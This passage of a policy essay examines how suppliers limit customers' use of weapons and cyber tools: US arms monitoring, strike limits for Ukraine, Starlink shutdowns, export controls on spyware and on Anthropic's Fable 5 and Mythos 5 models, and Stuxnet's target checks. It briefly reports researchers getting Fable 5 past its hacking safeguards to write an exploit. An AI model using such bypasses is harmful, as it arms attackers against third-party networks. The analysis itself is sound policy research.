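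None of these audits found that Ukraine had misused American weapons, though the January 2024 evaluation did not check for diversion. The Special Inspector General for Operation Atlantic Resolve's *Operation Atlantic Resolve Including U.S. Government Activities Related to Ukraine* (2026) reports that by mid-2026 the Pentagon had identified no credible evidence of illicit diversion or misuse. This is more reassuring about theft than about targets, because Golden Sentry mostly checked for missing items.

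Inspections become hardest during a war, when the customer is using the weapons most. This also happened in Israel, where the Pentagon had records for only 44 per cent of the sensitive items it was supposed to track in November 2024, down from 69 per cent before the war in Gaza (Defense News, 2025). Investigators blamed staff shortages and changed conditions in the country.

### When someone does report a breach

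The Pentagon's tracker listed 158 possible violations around the world in February 2025, most of them reported since 2019. Journalists or social media had revealed 12, and foreign partners had reported 15 themselves. Over roughly the same period, the State Department told Congress about three violations. It could not show GAO that it had assessed most of the others against the reporting rules. Of the 53 cases still open, 23 were more than three years old. The official responsible for one of them, the alleged transfer of an American military vehicle to a terrorist organisation, did not remember it.

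Many of these incidents may have been minor, since a missing lock on a storeroom can count as a violation. But GAO also examined 12 cases in detail and found that the United States had approved at least $46 billion in new arms sales to the countries involved while the cases were under investigation. The Act allows the government to end sales after a substantial violation, but only if the president or Congress finds that one occurred, and both may have other reasons to stay on good terms with the partner.

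The inspectors face that pressure too. A Pentagon official told GAO that embassy staff might not report badly secured night-vision devices, for fear of upsetting relations with the host country. Anthropic's engineers at the NSA would have a similar reason to keep quiet. But the State Department has sometimes acted. After confirming one unauthorised transfer, it paused security assistance to the country and redirected millions of dollars.

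Inspectors rarely check what a weapon hit, but for a time the State Department had a separate process for doing so. Starting in 2023, if the department received a report that a foreign force might have harmed civilians with American weapons, officials were supposed to establish whether an American weapon was involved and whether its use broke the agreement. The department told GAO in December 2025 that it no longer ran the process, because no statute required it and the department would not have enough resources. A month later, it said it still tracked incidents of civilian harm to inform its reviews of arms transfers.

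### The limits on strikes inside Russia

The United States went further with Ukraine and limited targets directly. When the Biden administration agreed in mid-2022 to send HIMARS, a truck-mounted rocket launcher, Ukraine promised not to fire it into Russian territory. The rule was fairly clear because both governments used Ukraine's internationally recognised borders. Crimea, which Russia annexed in 2014, counted as Ukraine, so Ukrainian forces could attack Russian bases there.

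In May 2024 Russian troops attacked the Kharkiv region from just across the border. Biden responded by letting Ukraine use American weapons against forces on the Russian side that were attacking or preparing to attack. American officials soon said this applied wherever Russian troops were crossing the border. The exception gave Ukraine a better chance of defending itself, though it was harder to apply than the original ban. An artillery battery shelling Kharkiv clearly qualified, but a fuel depot some distance behind it might not have.

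The exception did not cover ATACMS, a ballistic missile with a range of up to about 300 kilometres. Biden allowed its use inside Russia in November 2024, and officials expected Ukraine to use it mainly in the Kursk region, where Ukrainian troops were holding Russian territory. Two days after the news broke, Ukraine struck an ammunition depot in the neighbouring Bryansk region. The White House did not publicly treat this as a breach, so the permitted area was either larger than the early reports suggested or loosely defined.

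Under the Trump administration, the Pentagon began approving targets individually. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in August 2025 that an unannounced approval process had prevented ATACMS strikes inside Russia since late spring, according to the Kyiv Independent. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, devised the process, and Hegseth had the final say, according to Just Security's *Early Edition* (2025). Firstpost reports that the Pentagon refused at least one Ukrainian request to use ATACMS.

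Outsiders could not have worked out this rule from the government's statements and actions. Two days before the *Journal*'s report, Trump said that Ukraine had "no chance of winning" if it could not attack Russia. DW's *Ukraine wants US weapons to strike within Russia* (2025) observed that Washington was restricting strikes while supplying ERAM, another long-range missile. The block on ATACMS did not last, since Ukraine's military announced new ATACMS strikes inside Russia that November.

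Case-by-case approval solves much of the specification problem, because each proposed target gets a yes or a no. But the customer has to disclose its plans, wait for an answer and accept that the answer may depend on diplomacy at the time. Six months after these reports, Hegseth told Anthropic that no supplier could have a veto over the Pentagon's operations.

### Why Ukraine mostly complied

Ukraine spent much of 2024 publicly asking for permission to fire ATACMS into Russia, which suggests that it felt bound by the ban. Hardware limits may have been one reason. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in December 2022 that the Pentagon had secretly modified the HIMARS launchers it sent to Ukraine so that they could not fire long-range missiles, a restriction that needed no inspectors to enforce. Ukraine first fired ATACMS in October 2023, so by then the Pentagon had either reversed the change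 on some launchers or given Ukraine another way to fire them.

A range limit is a rough substitute for a target restriction. A launcher near the border could still fire a shorter-range rocket into Russia, and the modification also kept Ukraine from hitting distant bases in Crimea, which were permitted targets. NSO's block on American phone numbers had a similar fault. Still, the range limit ruled out the deepest strikes, which worried Washington most, and a Ukrainian commander could not bypass it by describing the target differently.

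Ukraine also relied on American targeting data for some missiles, which gave the Pentagon a say over weapons it had not supplied. Firstpost reports that the Pentagon's approval process covered Britain's Storm Shadow cruise missile because the missile uses American data. A commander who needs such data has to name the target before the strike, so the supplier can refuse. In the other cases so far, the supplier usually learned about a forbidden target afterwards, if at all.

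If Ukraine had broken the ban, Russia would probably have exposed it, because it had a strong incentive to publicise an American missile landing on its territory. A missile strike leaves a crater and fragments, and often appears in satellite images or residents' phone footage. The United States did not need access to Ukraine's records to learn of such a strike.

Finally, Ukraine needs more missiles, spare parts and repairs. The Special Inspector General for Operation Atlantic Resolve reports that Ukraine relies on foreign workshops for the most complex repairs, particularly on HIMARS and Patriot air-defence systems. Repairs and remote technical help from the United States and its partners returned 11 HIMARS and seven Patriot systems to full working order between April and June 2026.

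The American government can delay weapons for Ukraine even when allies pay for them. It provided no military aid through its Ukraine Security Assistance Initiative in the second quarter of 2026, according to Militarnyi's *USA Provided No Aid to Ukraine Under USAI Program* (2026). By June, allies had announced $6.3 billion for American weapons, but the American government still had to release them. YAC News' *Hegseth delays approval of 60 allied-funded Patriot interceptors for Ukraine* (2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that Hegseth had not yet approved 60 interceptors that allies had funded. The delay may have nothing to do with Ukraine's targets, but a country that depends on American approval for its weapons would think carefully before breaking an American rule.

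Withholding supplies is a blunt way to enforce a restriction. Ukraine needs Patriot interceptors to protect its cities, so holding them back to punish a forbidden strike would endanger civilians. The customer can also develop substitutes. Ukraine kept attacking Russia with its own long-range drones, which the American limits did not cover. By mid-2026 these drones had disrupted about 40 per cent of Russia's oil-refining capacity, according to the Special Inspector General.

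### Starlink near Crimea and Kherson

SpaceX could control Starlink more directly than the Pentagon could control a missile. A terminal has to report its position to the company's satellites to get service, so SpaceX can decide where terminals work. The company used that power in at least one disputed episode in September 2022, and reportedly in a second.

Walter Isaacson wrote in his 2023 biography of Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, that Musk had ordered engineers to turn off Starlink coverage near Crimea during a Ukrainian drone attack on the Russian fleet. Musk replied that coverage there had never been on and that he had refused a request to activate it, and Isaacson corrected his account. According to SBS's *'Ignorance and a big ego'* (2023), Musk had talked to senior Russian officials and feared a "mini-Pearl Harbor".

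The other episode took place around Kherson, a southern region that Ukraine was trying to retake. Reuters reported in July 2025 that Musk had told a senior engineer to cut coverage there, and that employees deactivated at least a hundred terminals. RBC-Ukraine says the shutdown probably also affected Russian-held territory, including parts of the Donetsk region. Ukrainian troops lost communications, surveillance drones stopped transmitting and long-range artillery had trouble aiming, according to Semafor's *Musk reportedly limited Ukraine’s Starlink access during 2022 counteroffensive* (2025). Dev.ua reports that SpaceX called the Reuters report "inaccurate".

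Critics objected that a company, and in effect one man, was deciding the course of a battle. In the Kherson case, Ukrainian officials made panicked calls to the Pentagon, which could offer little explanation, according to the Reuters investigation reprinted in The Asian Age (2025). If the account is right, even Ukraine's main military backer did not know why Ukrainian forces had lost communications during an offensive.

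The objection is much stronger for Kherson than for Crimea. A company can reasonably decline to extend its service for an attack that it thinks might start a wider war, and the customer can plan around the refusal. But cutting off soldiers who already depend on the service may get them killed, because they have no time to find an alternative. An AI developer enforcing a target restriction could similarly refuse to start a forbidden operation but avoid abandoning one halfway through without warning.

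The problem has continued under government control of the service. In 2023 the Pentagon began paying for Starlink in Ukraine under contract, and Ukraine's military now uses Starshield, a military version. President Zelenskyy said Ukraine had asked for American approval and more than $1 billion to use Starlink on Russian territory, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Sought Trump’s Approval to Use Starlink on Russian Territory, Zelenskyy Says*.

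On 14 October 2026, during a dispute between Trump and Zelenskyy, Ukrainian drones began losing their Starlink connections when they flew faster than 160 kilometres an hour. The threshold then fell to between 60 and 80 before rising again (Meduza, *How Ukraine’s military uses Starlink*, 2026). Militarnyi's *Restrictions on Starlink* (2026) says SpaceX imposed the restrictions without warning, at the White House's request. Washington did not confirm this, and a Ukrainian defence ministry source said on 15 October that service had fully resumed (Meduza, *Starlink service for Ukraine’s military fully resumes*, 2026). Two weeks later, Khimich still thought the wider dispute over military use would be hard to settle (*The untold story of Ukraine's Starlink crisis*, 2026).

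Speed was a useful stand-in for military use because few things on the ground travel at 160 kilometres an hour, so SpaceX did not have to know what a drone was going to attack. The lower threshold would also have affected ordinary vehicles. Meduza reported that several Ukrainian operations failed, and nothing suggests that the limit distinguished strikes inside Russia from strikes on occupied Ukrainian land.

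### From places to registered terminals

Once Russian troops had obtained Starlink terminals, limiting service by location could not separate their terminals from Ukrainian ones. Near the front, a Russian terminal might be a few kilometres from a Ukrainian one, and the line kept moving. Turning off service across the whole area would have hurt both sides.

In early 2026 Ukraine and SpaceX therefore turned to a list of approved devices. The list let registered terminals work while shutting out Russian ones, and officials updated it once a day, according to the Ukrainian computing magazine Компьютерное Обозрение's *Внесені в «білий список» Starlink працюють, а термінали росіян*. The Special Inspector General reports that Russian forces lost access in February. This disrupted their command systems and helped Ukraine retake some territory, but Russian forces had largely restored those systems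 by the end of June.

In November 2026, Regionews.UA's *Понад 160 Starlink для армії РФ* reported that two Ukrainians, paid by Russian handlers, had registered more than 160 terminals for the Russian army in the names of Ukrainian citizens, including children. The registration system could check that a terminal was on the list, but not who was using it. Separate accounts for each cyber unit would have the same weakness.

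### How cyber tools differ

| | Missile | Starlink terminal | Exploit or AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | Each missile has a serial number and works once. | A copied terminal would still need the company's satellites. | An operator can copy an exploit freely, and a customer-run model can write more. |
| Visibility | The strike leaves wreckage, and the victim usually notices. | The company can see where the terminal is, but not what it is helping to attack. | Spying may leave no sign that the victim notices. |
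| Resupply | The customer needs new missiles, parts and repairs. | The customer needs continuous service. | An exploit works until someone fixes the flaw, and a customer-run model does not run out. |
| Location | The missile's range limits what it can hit. | The terminal has to be where the customer uses it. | The operator, the model and the target can all be in different countries. |

Golden Sentry relies mainly on counting inventory, which is almost useless for exploits because they can be copied. An inspector who finds 40 missiles instead of 50 knows that ten are missing. But in the depot operation, the unit could use a copy of its router exploit against a clinic in Lisbon and still have the original file, so an inventory would show nothing wrong. The developer would have to monitor each use instead, as SpaceX can when a terminal connects.

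Russia can identify an ATACMS missile as American from its fragments. A hospital would notice a cyberattack that shut down its systems, but the code left behind may not show who launched the attack, as with spyware.

Developers have some control through resupply, since a cyber unit will eventually need new exploits and want better models. This control is weaker than a missile supplier's, because a single exploit may open thousands of networks before anyone fixes the flaw, while each missile can be used only once. A provider-run model gives the developer control closer to SpaceX's over Starlink, because the unit needs the service for every request.

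Location is the hardest of these limits to apply in cyberspace. Ukraine's border is mapped, and a launcher's position and range determine whether its missiles can cross it. An AI developer could probably tell which office in Maryland sent a request, but might not know whose network it concerned.

A cyber command also has less reason than Ukraine to ask its supplier about a target. Ukraine had to reveal some targets in advance because it needed American data to hit them. The NSA collects its own intelligence on foreign networks, probably far more than any AI company has.

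## Export controls: from intrusion software to the 2026 order on Mythos

A cyber command may never need to ask its supplier about a target, but it still has to obtain the tool. If the supplier is abroad, the supplier's government can require an export licence, which it can refuse or grant with conditions. Those conditions are enforceable under criminal law, unlike a developer's usage policy.

### How a licence limits use

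Suppose an American company wants to sell a foreign police force a system for breaking into phones. It first classifies the product by finding the matching entry on the Commerce Department's control list. The entry and the destination together determine whether the company needs a licence. If it does, the application has to name the end user, meaning the organisation that will operate the system, and describe how that organisation plans to use it.

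Licensing officers may also ask for an end-use certificate, in which the buyer signs an end-use clause like the one Israel requires from buyers of Pegasus and promises not to pass the product on. Because the exporter's government asked for the certificate, the company can't waive it to please a customer.

The government can then approve the sale with conditions, such as a limit on the number of copies. The penalties for a breach fall mainly on the exporter. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, a wilful violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. Commerce can also bar a company from exporting. The police force belongs to another government, which is unlikely to extradite its officers. In practice, the force risks little more than losing the product.

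Licensing officers can learn a lot about a sale before it happens, because the company has to tell them who the buyer is and what it is buying. They learn much less about whose phones the buyer, such as a police force, later hacks.

### The 2013 entry on intrusion software

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of about 40 countries that agree on lists of weapons and "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Each member writes the lists into its own law. In December 2013 the group added "intrusion software", which it defined as software designed to avoid detection by monitoring tools or to defeat a device's protections. To meet this definition, the software must also extract or change data, or make a program run instructions from outside.

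The members controlled the systems used to generate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, including technical know-how. They did not control the software itself. A company therefore needs a licence to sell the server that controls spyware abroad, but a traveller with spyware on her phone doesn't need one to cross a border.

Security researchers objected mainly to the control on know-how. A researcher in Berlin who finds a flaw in an American router has to explain to the manufacturer how an attacker could exploit it, and the explanation could count as technology for developing intrusion software. Companies that sell penetration-testing tools, which break into a client's network with permission, also expected to need licences for routine work. In May 2015 the US Commerce Department proposed an American version that would have required a licence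 for nearly every destination. It shelved the proposal after receiving many critical comments, and American negotiators took the issue back to Wassenaar.

In December 2017 the members exempted know-how exchanged for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response", so the exemptions depend on purpose. A description of the flaw in the depot's router is exempt if it goes to the manufacturer for repair, but may need a licence if it goes to a foreign intelligence service for an attack. Officials can usually tell the purpose from the recipient, so in practice the exemptions depend largely on who gets the information.

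### License Exception ACE

The United States adopted its own controls in a rule published in October 2021. According to the Federal Register's *Information Security Controls* (2021), the Commerce Department wanted them because the tools could be used for "surveillance, espionage, or other actions that disrupt, deny or ...". The rule also created License Exception Authorized Cybersecurity Exports, or ACE, which lets companies send the controlled items to most destinations without applying for a licence.

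Governments get stricter treatment than most private customers. The eCFR's *Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)* excludes any "government end user" in a long list of countries that raise concerns about national security, weapons proliferation or arms embargoes. Israel was on that list when Commerce wrote the rule, so an American company selling intrusion tools to Unit 8200 would have needed a licence. The definition covers anyone acting on a government's behalf, as well as internet providers and airports in which a government holds at least 25 per cent of the votes. It doesn't cover banks, insurers or civilian hospitals, even state-owned ones. The exclusion has narrow exceptions, for instance for some national teams that respond to computer security incidents.

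Whatever the destination country, an exporter also can't rely on ACE if it knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will use the item to affect a system or its data "without authorization by the owner, operator, or administrator". Thompson Hine's *BIS Finalizes Cybersecurity Export Control Rule* (2022) notes that Commerce added the same test to a separate exception for encryption products.

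An offensive cyber operation nearly always fails this test, because the target's owner hasn't agreed to the intrusion. But failing only means that the exporter has to apply for a licence, which Commerce may grant. The test also doesn't distinguish a Russian army depot from a clinic in Lisbon, since neither agreed. And it applies only to what the exporter knows or should know at the time of export, so it doesn't cover a forbidden target that comes to light a year later.

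### The EU's rules on cyber-surveillance

The EU's dual-use regulation (Regulation 2021/821) comes closer to protecting particular victims. It defines cyber-surveillance items as those specially designed for covert surveillance of people by monitoring, extracting, collecting or analysing data from information systems. A company needs authorisation to export such items, even unlisted ones, once the authorities have warned it that they may be intended for "internal repression" or serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law. If the company's own checks reveal such a purpose, it must tell the authorities, who then decide whether to require authorisation.

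This rule addresses the treatment of dissidents and journalists much better than espionage between states. A foreign agency that used a European tool to copy a Portuguese ministry's files would be spying, but probably not engaging in internal repression. A tool made only to shut down a power company's computers would not be a cyber-surveillance item, although the separate entry on intrusion software might cover it.

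The duty to report also depends on what the exporter finds out, which may be very little if it doesn't run the system itself.

### Hacking Team

Hacking Team, a spyware company in Milan, shows how such rules worked when the company and its government both had other reasons to approve a sale. In July 2015 hackers published about 400 gigabytes of the company's emails and documents, so outsiders could compare its promises with its internal records.

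In its *HT Partner Policy*, Hacking Team limited sales to governments, excluded countries blacklisted by bodies such as the UN and the EU, and promised to comply with the Wassenaar controls. The company reviewed customers before a sale and had set up a panel of experts. Its spyware also had an audit feature for the customer's administrators. Human Rights Watch's *Letter to Hacking Team* (2015) quotes a further promise to suspend support for customers who committed "gross human rights abuses" with the technology or broke the contract's terms on intended use. Citizen Lab's *Open letter to Hacking Team* quotes a company statement that without its support "the product soon becomes useless".

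Hacking Team had told UN investigators that it had no business relationship with Sudan, which was under an arms embargo. Dabanga's *'Hacking Team company sold surveillance tools to Sudan'* reports that the leak contained an invoice to the Sudanese government for €480,000, half the payment for the company's spyware. A company document listed Sudan as "not officially supported". ITPro's *Hacking Team data leak 'reveals links to Sudan and Russia'* describes an invoice from September 2012, more than a year before the Wassenaar entry, so export controls on intrusion software could not have stopped that sale.

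Ethiopia is a better test of the company's own rules. Human Rights Watch and Citizen Lab had reported that someone was using Hacking Team's spyware against employees of ESAT, an independent Ethiopian broadcaster, and Human Rights Watch blamed the Ethiopian government. The company apparently stopped supporting the Ethiopian agency and then resumed a few months later, according to Privacy International's *Eight things we know so far from the Hacking Team hack*. One internal email included a complaint about the agency's "clumsy" use of the product. Human Rights Watch (2015) reviewed the leaked files and found emails about new contracts with the agency, but no sign of a meaningful investigation.

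In reply, Hacking Team (2015) argued that the leak was only a partial record, which omitted phone calls and internal meetings, and that its clients operated the software. It had also told Human Rights Watch that facts were hard to establish because it didn't run the systems. The argument about missing records is reasonable, since an investigation can leave few emails, but it doesn't explain why the company was seeking more business from an agency it had stopped supporting.

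From the end of 2014, EU countries had to require licences for exports of intrusion software, so Italy's government could have restricted Hacking Team's sales. Instead, on 3 April 2015, the Italian economics ministry gave the company a global licence, which let it sell in 46 countries without seeking approval for each sale. Help Net Security's *Hacking Team's global export license revoked* lists the countries, which include Egypt, Bahrain, Kazakhstan and Ethiopia. Human Rights Watch had published its first report on surveillance in Ethiopia a year before the ministry granted the licence.

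The ministry revoked the global licence at the end of March 2016, almost nine months after the leak. Motherboard's *Hacking Team Has Lost Its License to Export Spyware* reports that the company then needed individual licences. *Italy's Hacking Team has license to sell abroad curbed* (2016) reports that the licence had never covered sales inside the EU and that a spokesman expected to win approvals for sales elsewhere.

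The ministry did not accuse anyone of misusing the spyware. An official told parliament that political conditions had changed in some of the destination countries, according to a translated newspaper article in Educational Software News' *Hacking Team* (2016). Privacy International's *Hacking Team's Global License Revoked by Italian Export Authorities* points to Egypt, whose relations with Italy had worsened after the torture and killing of the Italian student Giulio Regeni. If that was the reason, Italy revoked the licence because its view of a customer had changed, and the customer's use of the spyware may have had little to do with it.

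### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. The two share an underlying model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against hacking, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners for defensive work. Amazon researchers then found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws and, in one case, write code that exploited a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models could do the same.

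On 12 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote to Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". He threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg article in News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order restricted who could receive the models and where, but didn't forbid anyone to use them for hacking. An American could have kept using Fable 5 for any purpose Anthropic's rules and safeguards allowed, while a British hospital could not have used it to check its own network.

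### The legal basis

Lutnick cited two provisions, according to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. One allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other, section 744.22 of the export regulations, lets Commerce tell a company privately that it needs a licence because of "an unacceptable risk of use in, or diversion to" military intelligence work in countries such as China, Russia and Venezuela. Lawyers call such a notice an "is informed" letter.

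Section 744.22 depends mostly on who the customer is, although it looks like a rule about use. BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* defines a military-intelligence end use as work on certain military items that supports a military-intelligence end user, such as Russia's GRU. The section does not limit which networks the customer may attack.

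The order was also much broader than the provision behind it. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, Commerce has used such letters fairly often to control semiconductor exports to specific buyers in China, but never to cut off every foreigner. Lutnick mentioned the risk of diversion to Chinese and Russian military intelligence, according to a Reuters report in iTnews, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, but he didn't explain how it would happen. Four members of Congress from both parties asked him for the factual basis, and whether Commerce had followed the required consultation process, in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026).

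Lawyers also disagreed about whether using a model remotely is an export. Someone who sends Fable 5 a question receives an answer but not the model's weights, the trained parameters needed to run a copy. American law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. But the *Harvard Law Review* essay argues that answering a question doesn't release the technology behind the answer, and that Commerce has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations.

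One possible reply for the government was that a foreign laboratory can train its own model on many of another model's answers, so wide access might amount to a slow transfer of the technology. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, adds that an answer could be controlled technology if it contained the information needed to develop a controlled hacking tool. That would justify controls on some answers more easily than a ban on every foreign user. But he also points out that the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the law clearly covered it already.

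On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an American legal-technology company, asked a federal court to cancel the order (The Next Web, 2026). Commerce lifted the controls a week later.

Copying a model's weights onto a foreign agency's servers is the clearest case of an export, according to Rozenshtein, so Commerce could attach target restrictions to the transfer with some confidence. If the agency used the same model on Anthropic's servers, there might be no export. Export law therefore applies most clearly when the customer runs the model itself, which is also when the developer can see the least of how it is used.

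### Why Anthropic withdrew the models entirely

The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. and took effect immediately. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it disabled both models that night. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) says Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply. Checking the nationality of account holders would not have been enough, because many companies had built the models into their own products and internal tools. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that a foreign employee could be using a controlled model indirectly through such a tool.

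So few organisations used Mythos 5 that Anthropic could have listed them by hand. But the order also covered the foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A bank in New York, for example, could not keep using the model until it had worked out which of its security staff were neither citizens nor permanent residents. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) suggests that shutting everything down may also have served a political purpose. That is possible, but the practical reasons seem sufficient to explain it.

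Lutnick restored access in stages. On 26 June he removed the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for the organisations listed in an annex to his letter, and for their foreign employees and Anthropic's. The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations* (2026) put the number of organisations at more than 100. Fable 5 remained restricted, and Lutnick could change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, while Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over which other partners could have Mythos 5.

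### Who receives a capability and whom they attack

Each of these rules mainly controls who receives a capability, which is sensible because the recipient is usually known when the government has to decide. The exporter has the recipient's name and address, which officials can check against their intelligence files. An agency may not choose a target until months later, and it does so in secret. Reddie similarly writes that the most serious risks of AI come from use rather than possession, while export controls are designed to regulate transfers.

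Commerce could still write a target restriction into a licence. If Anthropic applied to install Mythos on the servers of an allied country's cyber command, Commerce could approve on condition that the command never used the model to impair a hospital or a civilian electricity supplier. Anthropic would see no more of the command's work than it saw of the Pentagon's, but the American government might detect a violation. The NSA is much better placed than a software company to notice an attack on a hospital in a third country and recognise who was behind it.

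That approach does not restrict American agencies, so export law does not help an American developer limit Cyber Command's targets. When Anthropic supplies a model to the NSA in Maryland, nothing leaves the country and no foreigner receives it. For transfers abroad, License Exception GOV covers certain exports to American agencies and personnel, and section 744.22 expressly keeps part of that exception available. Some NSA teams did lose Mythos 5 in June, but the order was aimed at foreigners.

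### The threat of losing a licence

A defender of export controls could answer that they influence use indirectly, because nobody wants to lose a licence, and the June order supports this argument well. Lutnick didn't specify in his letter how Fable 5 should behave. Within three weeks, though, Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, although it also interrupted harmless coding work more often. Anthropic had also promised to inform the government of malicious activity and to give it earlier access to powerful models. In the letter that ended the controls, Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose them if Anthropic broke its commitments.

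The company did all this even though it thought the order unjustified and lawyers doubted it was valid. Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce adviser, thought the letter "so badly drafted it might not restrict API/chatbot access at all", according to Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models*. Few companies will test that theory if they risk a criminal charge by doing so. Other developers have reason to be careful too. In August the administration reportedly finished a "voluntary framework" for advanced models but didn't publish it, and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary only in name.

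However, it was the exporter, Anthropic, that changed its behaviour, by altering a product that it ran on its own servers and could inspect. A foreign agency running its own copy would risk losing only support and new versions. For spyware that risk is considerable, and it probably helps explain why some of NSO's customers accepted limits under Israel's licensing system. A cyber command with a copy of a strong model could manage without support or new versions for much longer than a spyware customer could.

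The threat also works only if the licensing government objects to the target. Italy approved sales to Ethiopia after the abuse there had become public. An American administration might punish an ally for disrupting a hospital in Portugal, but would be less likely to punish it for disrupting one in Iran. The developer would have no licence condition of its own to enforce.

Axios reports that losing the models also weakened the cyber capabilities of American allies, which had done nothing to provoke the order. After those 18 days without access, an allied agency may insist on running its own copy next time, or choose a weaker open-weight model that no foreign government can withdraw. Either choice would make it harder for an American developer to limit the agency's targets.

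## Stuxnet and NotPetya: limits written into the weapon

Contracts and export licences work as limits on a customer only if someone learns what the customer did. Malware, software that harms or spies on its victims, can contain its own limit. Its author can program it to examine each computer it reaches and do damage only where it finds a particular configuration. This check needs no inspector and keeps working after the author has lost contact with the malware.

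### How Stuxnet recognised its target

Stuxnet was built to sabotage the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran, and journalists have traced it to the United States and Israel. The plant spun uranium gas in thousands of fragile centrifuges, and small industrial computers called controllers ran the valves and motors. Stuxnet changed the controllers' instructions to make centrifuges break.

Stuxnet had to pass through ordinary Windows computers to reach the controllers, and many of those computers had nothing to do with Natanz. The *Stuxnet Dossier*, a 2011 analysis by the security company Symantec, describes how Stuxnet searched for computers with the Siemens software that engineers use to program controllers. *Limiting viral spread* (Kaminska, Broeders and Cristiano, 2021) explains that it then looked for a certain type of controller and checked whether that controller was connected to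 a certain type of motor equipment running at the speeds used at Natanz. Stuxnet interfered with the motors only if everything matched.

The check identified equipment, not its owner. It worked as a target restriction because few other plants, if any, ran the same equipment in the same way.

By 29 September 2010 Symantec had counted about 100,000 computers infected with Stuxnet, roughly 60 per cent of them in Iran. The damage was far more limited. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, used international inspectors' reports to estimate that Iran had replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, more than a tenth of the 8,692 installed at the peak. They thought Stuxnet was a reasonable explanation but could not confirm it, since Iran's centrifuges often broke anyway.

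*To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) reports that each controller attacked by the later version of Stuxnet ran the motors of 164 centrifuges, so Stuxnet could have broken about 1,000 centrifuges through as few as six controllers. Kaminska and colleagues write that Stuxnet did not release its payload, the part that does the damage, outside Natanz. The oil company Chevron found Stuxnet on its systems but suffered no damage.

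### The knowledge behind the check

The attackers needed to know the plant extremely well. According to Kaminska and colleagues, a mole visited Natanz several times to collect details of its systems, and the attackers updated the code to match. Langner concludes that they must also have tested the malware on a working copy of the centrifuge installation, filled with real uranium gas.

Even then, the check could easily have failed to recognise its target. Langner writes that almost any change in the plant's configuration could have made the first version useless, and Iran did later change how many centrifuges it grouped together. Albright and colleagues suggest that one section of the plant may have escaped because it used motor equipment from other suppliers. Such a failure was safe for everyone else, because Stuxnet did no damage unless it found a match. A weapon designed to attack everything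 except recognised hospitals would damage any hospital it failed to recognise.

Natanz was also unusually easy to describe in code. As Langner points out, power stations and chemical plants around the world use standard designs from a handful of vendors, so a check for a military base's power supply might also match a civilian one. The Russian depot in the earlier example would be even harder to single out, since clinics use the same router. The unit would need a more specific identifier, such as a serial number or machine name, and might learn it only after breaking in.

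### Spread

The check limited where Stuxnet did damage but didn't stop it from spreading. *Stuxnet 0.5*, by McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues, reports that the earliest known version, which was circulating by 2007, spread only through infected project files for the Siemens software. Later versions could also copy themselves across local networks and through USB sticks. Langner suspects that the attackers had lost their earlier way of getting the malware into the plant.

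The later versions spread between computers that shared a network or exchanged USB sticks, and still did not pick internet addresses at random. But contractors who worked at Natanz had other clients, so an infected laptop could bring Stuxnet to a cement plant, where another contractor might pick it up, and remote connections could then carry it to other continents. Symantec traced 12,000 infections to five organisations, all with a presence in Iran. Most of those infections came from a version completed in March 2010, after Iran had replaced the centrifuges, though Symantec had recovered few samples of the earlier version.

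Symantec called the infections elsewhere "collateral damage", while Kaminska and colleagues treat Stuxnet as an example of restraint. Both descriptions are fair, because the other victims' machinery kept working but they had to remove the malware from their computers. Stuxnet also sent the names and addresses of infected computers back to its operators, which, as Langner notes, could have revealed the contractors' other clients. If it had infected a hospital, it would have breached the sample network clause's ban on entry but not the narrower clause, which forbids only impairing the hospital's services.

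The attackers could not fully recall Stuxnet either. Langner found nothing in the malware that could have disabled the malicious code on an infected controller. In August 2010 Iran blocked the connections the attackers had used to monitor and update Stuxnet, and after that it ran on its own. Kaminska and colleagues write that the attackers could probably have deleted it from computers outside the target but chose not to.

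### Gauss and the locked payload

Researchers could read Stuxnet's check because its developers had not protected the code. *On Gauss* (2012), a cryptography blog post, suggests that this led the makers of Gauss, another piece of malware, to encrypt part of their code. Kaspersky Lab, a Russian security company, recorded more than 2,500 Gauss infections in 2012, mostly in the Middle East.

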